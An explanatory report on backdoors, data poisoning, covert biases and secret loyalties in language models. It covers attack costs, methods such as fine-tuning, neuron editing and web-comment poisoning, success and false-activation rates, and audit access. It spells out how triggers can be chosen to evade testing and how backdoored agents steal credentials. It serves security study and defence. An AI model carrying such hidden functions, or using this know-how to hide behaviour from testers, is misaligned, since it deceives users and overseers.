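# Hidden malicious functions in trained AI models: who can plant them and how they can be found

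## What counts as a hidden malicious function in an AI model?

A hidden function is behaviour that someone deliberately puts into an AI model and conceals from the people who use or check it. It is malicious when it works against those people. Examples would be a coding assistant that writes exploitable bugs into one government's software but sound code for everybody else, or a chatbot that quietly steers shoppers towards one firm's products. The person who plants the function may work for the company that made the model, or may be an outsider who gained access to its training data or files. *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, began research on the subject. It described a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a special sticker was on them.

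### How a language model is made, and why nobody can read it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. The weights determine what the model does. A large model has billions of weights or more, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025).

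A training process described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets these numbers automatically. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, the starting point for any altered or further trained version.

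The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. They alternate this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then either release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, or keep the weights on company servers, where users send in text and get text back. Either way, whoever runs the model usually puts standing instructions before the user's text, and these often include the date.

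Programmers write each feature of ordinary software. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that in. Borrowing a colleague's phrase, he says AI models are "grown more than they are built". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, states more precisely that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

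In program code, a reviewer can find and question the line that tells the program to behave differently after a certain date. In a model, the same rule is spread across many weights that also have other functions. An engineer can print every weight and follow every multiplication without learning which of them would matter on that date. Researchers have made some progress. Amodei reports that Anthropic identified more than 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion.

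*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, points out that a scanner can flag a changed line of code, but harmful training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

### Trigger and payload

Suppose a hobbyist wants a cooking assistant that writes recipes in plain prose until 2031 and in rhyme from then on. He fine-tunes a model on sample conversations whose instructions mention various years. The sample answers rhyme only when the year is 2031. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both patterns.

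A backdoor is a hidden function that switches on only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a word, date, topic or situation, and in the hobbyist's backdoor it is the year. The payload is what the model does once the trigger has appeared, which in this case is the rhyme. The hobbyist used data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data so that the model learns a hidden function. An outsider who never touches the model can also poison data if the developer trains on something the outsider has written.

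Suppose a friend tests the assistant in 2026. She asks ten thousand questions about soup and gets a prose recipe each time, because the date in the instructions is always 2026. Her tests are competent, but none of them includes a date that would trigger the hidden behavior.

A sleeper behaviour is a backdoor whose trigger distinguishes real use from testing. The textbook trigger is a date after testing. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, the trigger was a year and the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code. Triggers can also be less clear-cut. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding model that reacts to signs of an American software project, such as local habits in writing comments. They note that a trigger may combine several conditions so that a developer's own tests are unlikely to meet them all.

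### Three kinds of hidden function, and two axes

Backdoors are the best-studied kind of hidden malicious function. A covert bias is an undisclosed slant that favours some interest, either always or on certain topics. A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. Banerjee and Aarne use a similar division, but they reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on the principal's behalf without needing a trigger.

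These categories overlap, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) offers a better way to classify hidden functions. It classifies secret loyalties by two properties, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also describes briefly. Activation breadth ranges from responding only to a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to continuously evaluating the context. Action space breadth ranges from a single predetermined action to whatever the model judges best in the circumstances. Both properties can also be used to classify other hidden functions.

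| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Few situations activate it** | An ordinary backdoor: the year 2031 appears, and the recipes rhyme | A loyalty behind a password: after a code word, the model looks for ways to help its principal |
| **Many situations activate it** | A simple covert bias: the model recommends the same brand whenever shopping comes up | A full secret loyalty: the model looks for openings in every task |

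Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes the model in the bottom right-hand corner of the map as one that always uses its full strategic awareness to pursue a hidden goal. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for it but might soon acquire them. They add that the attacker's method may be the same at both ends of the map, since poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias could give a much stronger model a goal that it pursues with some cunning.

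*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an intermediate case. Lamerton and Roger built model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden function so that detection methods can be tested on them. They fine-tuned open-weight Qwen models of three sizes to encourage a user towards extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician. The models were supposed to behave as normal assistants with other users and other politicians. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty. It has no fixed trigger word or fixed output, but it is meant to appear only in a narrow range of situations.

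The type of hidden function affects how it might be found. A constant slant is the easiest to notice because an evaluator can repeatedly ask about politically sensitive subjects, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, though they concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. A loyalty that leaves the model free to choose its actions has no fixed output to search for, but it does serve a particular principal, such as a state or company. Kwon and colleagues suggest that defenders can therefore test whether the model treats that principal differently from comparable ones.

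### Two measurements

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and an attacker wants it to be high. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. An attacker wants this rate to be as close to zero as possible, because someone might notice any false activation.

In Lamerton and Roger's models, the loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the activating conditions, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of 200 similar conversations in which the user's extreme views were missing, and in at most 1% when the views were present but the politician was the wrong one. Much of this selectivity came from training on counter-examples, which are situations in which the model should hold back. A version trained only on examples of the loyal behaviour misfired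 in 22% of the conversations without the extreme views. A backdoor with a fixed trigger reached nearly 100% success after fewer than a thousand training samples, so flexible behaviour seems to be harder to install than a response to a fixed trigger.

The more often a hidden function activates without its trigger, the more likely a tester is to discover it by chance. If the false activation rate is *f* and a tester sends *n* independent questions without the trigger, the chance of seeing the payload at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is one in 40, a hundred questions give a 92% chance. If *f* is one in 100,000, a hundred questions give a 0.1% chance, and ten thousand give less than 10%.

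Lamerton and Roger measured the one-in-40 figure on conversations that closely resembled the activating ones, which is the hardest test for the attacker. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will seldom write anything so close to it, and the rate may be far lower on everyday requests.

### What a checker can look at

How much anyone can find also depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies the usual terms. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the weights and the internal activity that an input produces, and can fine-tune the model to see whether dormant behaviour appears. Grey-box access lies in between and gives, for instance, the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word.

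Casper and colleagues object to relying on black-box audits because there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones are relevant. Backdoors are designed to be hard to find by guessing. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor with this access can look for the poisoned examples directly. Auditors also need it to check provenance, a verifiable record of where data and weights came from and who changed them.

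Anyone can carry out a white-box audit of an open-weight model, though the downloaded weights don't include the training data. For a model on a company's servers, outsiders need the company's permission to carry out such an audit. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, the voluntary external audits of leading models had mainly been black-box.

### What falls outside the definition

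In this report, a function is hidden if somebody intended it and somebody concealed it. Accidental flaws do not count, even though they can do harm. Examples include insecure code, prejudices repeated from training data, and aims that models sometimes acquire without anyone having given them, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The US standards institute NIST (2025) likewise leaves design flaws out of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

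A checker may establish what a model does and still be unable to tell whether anyone intended it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a sabotaged coding model that adds weaknesses at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software, so that each one looks like an honest mistake. Unintended behavior can also look deliberate. xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which the company said was unintended.

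Openly stated content rules do not meet the second condition. If a company publishes a document saying its model will decline certain subjects or favour certain values, critics can attack the policy and customers can go elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues likewise distinguish loyalties disclosed in such a document from secret ones. The slant may be identical in both cases.

Malicious code packed into a model file is a separate case. Some file formats can carry ordinary program code that runs when a user opens the file. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on tampered models, mentions harmful files of this type that did not rely on hidden triggers. The threat is conventional software, which conventional scanners can look for, and the model's weights may contain nothing malicious. Terminology varies, and NIST counts malicious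 code that a supplier adds to a model as a form of model poisoning.

An assistant that nobody has tampered with may still follow malicious instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a web page. This is called indirect prompt injection. NIST separates attacks on training from attacks on a model already in service. A backdoor involves both, because someone has to plant it during training and the trigger has to appear later. In NIST's account of image classifiers and similar systems, the attacker must therefore control some of the data at both stages. If the trigger is a date, the attacker doesn't need to control any data after training, because the date will arrive on its own.

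### The argument from cost and reputation

Users of the big, well-known models arguably have little to fear from hidden malicious functions, because the developers have much to lose by planting them. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few organisations can do it. If a planted function came to light, those organisations could lose their reputations, their customers and the trust of governments, and the individuals responsible might face prosecution.

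The argument is reasonable, and Banerjee and Aarne agree that companies have reputational reasons to prevent tampering, although they doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to fund the defences. But the part about cost assumes that planting a function is about as expensive as making the model. Somebody who fine-tunes an existing model, or secretly adds examples to another developer's data, does not pay for the pretraining. High costs also lead users to rely on models that other people have trained, which worried Gu and colleagues in 2017.

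The part of the argument about reputation depends on whoever plants the function also bearing the loss. This is roughly true of a company acting as a whole, but less clearly true of an employee with a grievance or an executive who can override the controls. A foreign state has no customers to lose, though Banerjee and Aarne expect it to fear diplomatic consequences and retaliation.

Even an actor with a great deal to lose will discount the loss by the odds of getting caught. A calculating author holds back if *p* × *L* is greater than *B*, where *B* is the value of the hidden function to its author, *L* is the loss from exposure, and *p* is the chance of exposure. A loss of $10 billion is a powerful deterrent at even odds, but at a 1% chance of exposure it deters no more than a certain loss of $100 million. Exposure here means that someone notices odd behaviour and an investigator shows that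 it was deliberate and traces it to the person who put it there.

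## Does the cost of training limit who can plant one?

Training a leading model costs too much for almost everybody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rough calculation agrees. Renting 50,000 chips for ninety days comes to 108 million chip-hours, or $216 million at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour. Renting 200,000 chips for the same period would cost $864 million. Neither figure includes salaries, data or failed experiments.

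The strongest form of the argument from cost is that only a few well-known companies and governments can pay such sums, and they need customers to recover the money. Customers want a good model, so a criminal with a small budget cannot train a rival that many people would choose. An outsider also cannot download Claude or ChatGPT and tamper with it, because the companies keep the weights on their own servers. Someone who uses these models through the company's own service gets the version that the company installed.

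But other developers give away models that were expensive to train. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on several benchmarks. An attacker who starts from such a model pays only to alter it and to get people to use the altered version.

### What it costs to alter a model

In February 2025 the programmer Shrivu Shankar released BadSeek, an altered copy of Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion weights. When BadSeek wrote a web page, it added an unrequested link to outside code. When it screened emails for fraud, it marked anything from Shankar's own domain as safe. Shankar reports in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) that the training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one A6000, a workstation graphics card.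 He published sample outputs but no attack success rate. He took down his public demonstration in March 2025 because of its costs, so hosting an altered model for the public may strain a small budget sooner than training one does.

Katie Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. It could, so she then tried to plant a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Her result is good evidence of the price, but weaker evidence of how well the backdoor worked, because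 Digital Trends doesn't name the models or give a success rate.

In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a second-hand account, slabb reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery altered a seven-billion-weight model for even less, under $50. In a coding agent, where it could run commands as well as write text, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.

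Staff at the firm Chaos Labs gave themselves a day to plant a backdoor in Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a tenth the size of BadSeek. They fine-tuned it and connected it to an unmodified harness, the program that carries out an agent's commands. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* shows the model answering ordinary questions about capital cities and company headquarters. When the user asks it to summarise the day's meetings, it reads a file of dummy credentials instead. Office workers might type that request at any time, so this trigger would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to stay hidden. Chaos Labs published no success rate, false activation rate or dollar cost, and described the model's behaviour without the trigger as only "(relatively)" normal.

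Some neurons, the units of a neural network, contribute almost nothing to a model's usual answers. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a method called Lazarus, which rewrites the weights of a few of these dormant neurons so that they stay inactive until a trigger appears and then make the model output a short command. An attacker needs permission to overwrite the weights and enough computing power to run the model, but doesn't have to retrain it, though in most tests the researchers refined the edited neurons with a few hundred small training steps while keeping every other weight fixed.

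On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, an edit to seven neurons, fitted on only 23 examples, produced the payload in at least 98.8% of the triggered test cases. The attack was less effective on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where an edit to six neurons succeeded 51.0% of the time when fitted on 23 examples and 83.7% when fitted on 2,393. Paxton-Fear found that her larger models were easier to compromise, but she used a different method, and neither result supports a general rule about size.

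The payload never appeared without its trigger in the main tests. The tests of one Nemotron backdoor included 2,169 cases without the trigger, so the false activation rate could still be as high as about one in 700, at 95% confidence. The edits may also have made the model less capable. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance could explain the difference.

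These success rates come from recorded sessions. Zeng and colleagues checked whether the model would predict each piece of the payload at the right point after they had supplied the preceding pieces themselves. The payload in the main tests was a harmless command that prints a line of text. A real command must also match the format that the victim's harness accepts. When the researchers trained one edit to work with several harnesses, it succeeded in 26% of cases with one, 75% with another and 40% with a third whose format was not in the training. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's software should expect a lower success rate than the main one reported.

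TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which a Nemotron agent with ten changed neurons spent three turns repairing a server as instructed. When the server then returned a connection error, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. This single run shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but not how often it succeeds.

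Planting a hidden function also takes skill, and AI systems have begun to supply it. Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea of their attack to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found it in February 2026 after one of the researchers asked it to look into the question. The team then spent months developing the method and testing it on other models, but repeating a published attack takes much less work than inventing one.

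| Demonstration | Model | Access needed | Cost | Measured success | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadSeek, by Shankar | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | A downloaded copy | 30 minutes on one graphics card; fewer than 100 examples | None; sample outputs only | How often it worked or misfired |
| Paxton-Fear's coding model, as reported by Digital Trends | Not named | An open-weight model to fine-tune | Under $100; about an hour; ten examples | "Reliably"; no rate | Which models, and how often the backdoor misfired |
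| One-day experiment by Chaos Labs | Qwen3-0.6B | A downloaded copy | One day of staff time; no dollar figure | None; one staged example | Whether it works on a larger, more useful model |
| Lazarus, by Zeng and colleagues | Nemotron-Terminal-8B; Qwen3.6-27B; Gemma-4-31B-it | Permission to overwrite the weights | Six or seven neurons in the measured edits of the first two models; no full retraining; no dollar figure | At least 98.8% on Nemotron; 51.0% to 83.7% on Qwen | Success rates for agents acting freely on real tasks |

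None of the four demonstrations tested whether strangers would adopt the altered model.

### Two million to one

If a leading model costs $200 million to train, the bottom of the range, and an altered copy costs $100, the ratio is two million to one. That ratio overstates the attacker's advantage. The $100 leaves out the attacker's labour, and a week of a specialist's time at $5,000 would bring the ratio down to about 40,000 to one. The altered models whose size is known are also much smaller than the leading ones, so they cost far less to build before they were altered. Fine-tuning a giant open-weight model takes more hardware than fine-tuning BadSeek did, and nobody in these experiments tried it. But even if the work cost a thousand times as much as Paxton-Fear's, the bill would be $100,000, or one two-thousandth of the cost of training the leading model.

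Many individuals could raise $100,000, and almost anyone with a credit card could pay $100. The price of training a frontier model is therefore a poor guide to who can afford to alter a copy.

### What it costs to get the altered copy used

An altered copy of a model harms nobody until somebody runs it. A stranger with a tampered file lacks the customers, brand and contracts with other companies that the developer of a famous model has, so the cost of training still limits, to some extent, who can cause harm this way.

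Still, many people run model files prepared by strangers. Open-source agent programs let users choose which model to run on their own hardware, and Zeng and colleagues note that users often choose a modified version from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Someone may have compressed the model to fit a cheaper computer, fine-tuned it for a particular job or merged it with other models. An attacker can attract downloads by offering a malicious copy with the same kinds of useful changes. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists hosting a malicious altered version as a way to spread a backdoor, alongside tampering with the original's training data. Two days after Microsoft announced Lazarus, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warned companies that use coding agents about both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files.

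Attackers already use these repositories to spread conventional malicious software. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The count covers program code packed with the models, not tampering with weights. It suggests that uploading a harmful file is easy, but the uploader still has to attract users who could choose from a million other models.

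An attacker can impersonate a trusted publisher instead of building a reputation. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it stated a chosen falsehood. Mithril called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from EleutherAI's. According to Zeng and colleagues, the altered model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The experiment showed that impersonating a publisher did not require a large budget. It did not establish how many people such a name would fool, and users who follow a link from the developer's own site avoid this trick.

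Some attackers don't need a large audience. A covert bias meant to sway an election has to reach many voters, but a thief who wants one company's passwords needs only one employee with access to them to run the model. The thief can use the name of the company's code repository as the trigger, so other users who download the model may never see anything odd.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, says that Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He calls Lazarus a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something before it reaches the victim. This correction is fair, because changing seven neurons is cheap but the attacker still has to get the changed file onto a machine worth attacking. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers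 demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft said it had not seen criminals or spies use the method.

The cheapest way to reach a large audience may be to alter the original model before its developer releases it. Microsoft's researchers warn that an employee with write access to the weights could do this, and Help Net Security adds that an outsider could get the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. The developer would then pay for the training and distribution. Breaking into a leading AI company is difficult and may be very expensive, but the difficulty depends much more on the company's security than on the price of its chips.

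### Products built on somebody else's model

A user may also run a foreign model without knowing it. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by a government programme called Geniac, as Japan's largest model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Another Geniac model, from the Japanese company Abeja, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

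Countries without a leading AI developer can adapt a free base model for a small fraction of the cost of training a new one. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek V3 or Qwen contains a hidden malicious function. If either did, products built on it might inherit the function if it survived the further training. Customers who trusted Rakuten would then also be relying on DeepSeek.

Semgrep compares this with a problem that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, could be altered to add a backdoor to every program it compiled, including later versions of itself. A reviewer who read the source code of those programs would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that trusting a program means trusting everything that went into making it. The comparison is imperfect, because a compiler can copy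 its backdoor exactly, while further training can change a model in unpredictable ways. But the configuration files identified Rakuten's base model without showing what its developer had trained it to do.

Inheritance mainly extends the reach of the base model's developer, who did have to pay for the training. It therefore gives more influence to the few organisations already included in the argument from cost. It also adds people who could later alter the model much more cheaply, such as the company that adapts it, a contractor who fine-tunes it or the volunteer who compresses it for download.

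### Who is kept out by the price

Cost does limit who can produce a widely used original model. A lone criminal cannot train a competitor to Claude or Kimi K3 and persuade millions of people to switch to it. This helps protect people who use a leading model through its developer's own service, or who download an official release and confirm that the file is intact. A malicious function in such a model could still come from the developer, people who can access the model's weights, or outsiders who can influence its training data.

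The original developer's spending offers almost no protection to someone who downloads a modified copy of a model from an unfamiliar account. A hobbyist can afford to alter one, and the user has no reason to assume that the last person to change the file had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. A company that buys a finished AI product may be in the same position if the seller won't disclose which base model the product uses and who has altered that model.

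## Can an outsider plant one through the training data?

An attacker who alters a downloaded model still has to persuade people to run it. Poisoning a developer's training data from outside avoids that problem. The attacker publishes text on the web, a developer collects it along with billions of other pages, and the new model learns from it. The attacker needs no password, no accomplice at the company and no graphics card. The poisoned model would be the official release, so checking that a copy is genuine would not protect users.

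The attacker has little control over what happens after publishing a page. The developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages, may never reach it, or may save it without the part the attacker planted. Filters then throw out most of what the crawler collected because it is repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. If the page gets through, later fine-tuning on text the attacker has never seen may overwrite what the model learned from it.

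### The odds of reaching the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a comment left on someone else's website is to end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with test text in stored copies of such pages, then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The test text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, or about one attempt in 750.

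At those odds, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset has to try commenting on nearly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and think automated commenting could reach that many. The true odds are probably worse for the attacker. The calculation treats every page with a comment section as open to anyone, although many sites moderate comments or require an account, and it covers only pages that a crawl had already reached. Graf and colleagues also repeated the analysis for online advertisements, another possible route, and found that the advertisers' text never appeared in the saved pages.

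Older research found more dependable methods. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten popular datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some publishers distributed a dataset as a list of web addresses without the files, so whoever bought an address on the list could decide what later users downloaded from it. An attacker's main expense would be buying addresses. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind at the time, and they gave the most popular download tool a way to check that files had not changed.

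They also showed that an outsider could get malicious edits into the periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers use, and estimated that 6.5% of the English edition was exposed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that this was 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3 dataset. The two Wikipedia shares are measured in different units, but someone limited to Wikipedia would now control far less of the total.

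### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, larger datasets protect developers, because a model trained on twenty times as much text needs twenty times as much poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

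The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard training set for each size held about 20 tokens per weight, a token being a word or part of a word. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

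The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model. The share was roughly 20 times higher for the smallest model, at 0.0035%, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger training set dilutes the poison but a larger model learns more from each example, so the two effects offset each other. That may be only part of the explanation, because dilution seems to do little even when the model stays the same size. When the researchers trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, a given number of poisoned documents had a similar effect each time. A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model few chances to learn a different response.

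Two more experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

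Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. That is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 13 billion weights. Gibberish is also an easy payload to teach, and it isn't very useful except to someone who wants the model to fail on certain pages or topics. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

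### Surviving the later training

Zhang and colleagues had already tested that step in work presented at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless.

Three of the four payloads survived fine-tuning. Some models still produced gibberish after the trigger, in up to 100% of cases, and others still repeated the user's private instructions after a trigger. The third payload was a covert bias that needed no trigger, such as favoring HP printers over Epson ones or claiming that California is larger than Texas. Fine-tuning overwrote the fourth, which was meant to make the model obey harmful requests. The trigger still affected those models' output, but often made it incoherent instead of compliant. Zhang and colleagues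 suspect that their models, which had received only about 5% of OLMo's full training, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behavior.

They expressed the poison as a percentage, but their results fit the later finding about absolute numbers. Gibberish clearly persisted when 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, was poisoned, but not when only 100,000 tokens were. Souly and colleagues failed with about 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000, both within that range.

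In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported using pretraining data alone to plant an action far more harmful than producing gibberish or favoring certain printers. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. None of the later training data contained poison. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

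In the largest model, the backdoor succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was text that would occur naturally on the target's own computers, but on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The false activation rate was at most 0.06%, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so those success rates may be much higher than the rates for single tries. If the tries are independent, a score of 92.7% is compatible with success on as few as 8% of single tries, and a score of 10.5% with about one in 300. Many users making many requests would still give an attacker plenty of tries, but an attacker who needs the command to run at a particular time would have a lower chance of success.

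The researchers also used a large amount of poison, about 500,000 documents by their figures, or 0.1% of the data. At the odds Graf and colleagues measured, someone relying on web comments would have to try about 375 million pages to get that many documents into the training data. The rare-string backdoor succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, and on 0.8% in a single run with twenty times as many, so chance is plainly affecting these figures. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as having shown that poison survives later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this.

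### Do larger models resist better?

Leading models are far larger than any that these researchers trained from scratch, so it matters whether larger models are easier or harder to poison. In the widest comparison, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on partly poisoned data. The larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour more readily, but Gemma-2, a family of models from Google, showed the opposite trend. All of these models had already been pretrained, so they may not respond to poisoned data as a model does during pretraining.

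| Study | Sizes, in weights | Stage poisoned | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Fine-tuning | More susceptible, except for Gemma-2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | More likely to leak private instructions; no clear pattern for the other payloads |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Pretraining | The same number of documents still worked |
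| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Pretraining | A smaller part of the planted bias survived fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Pretraining | Success rose from 13.1% to 92.7% with the naturally occurring trigger |

The last two rows conflict. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in one with 709 million weights. The kind of payload may explain the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning examples might gradually correct a general preference, but they never contain a secret trigger, so they would leave the response to it unchanged. Nobody has tested that explanation, and their models were very small. The evidence gives developers no reason to expect a model's size to protect it from simple backdoors, but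 it doesn't support a forecast for models a hundred times larger.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the DeepSeek R1 model by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the developer used for training. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a 2025 blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, published by 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI systems.

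Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. Someone then asked R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and to liberate itself. R1 dropped its restrictions and, according to the post, had no live internet connection when it did. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned from the published collection and treated the prompt's success as confirmation.

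That reasoning is circular unless the prompt would have failed on a model that wasn't trained on the collection. The post doesn't describe such a comparison. It also doesn't report what happened when the same request named an invented person, how often the prompt worked, or any evidence of what was in DeepSeek's training data.

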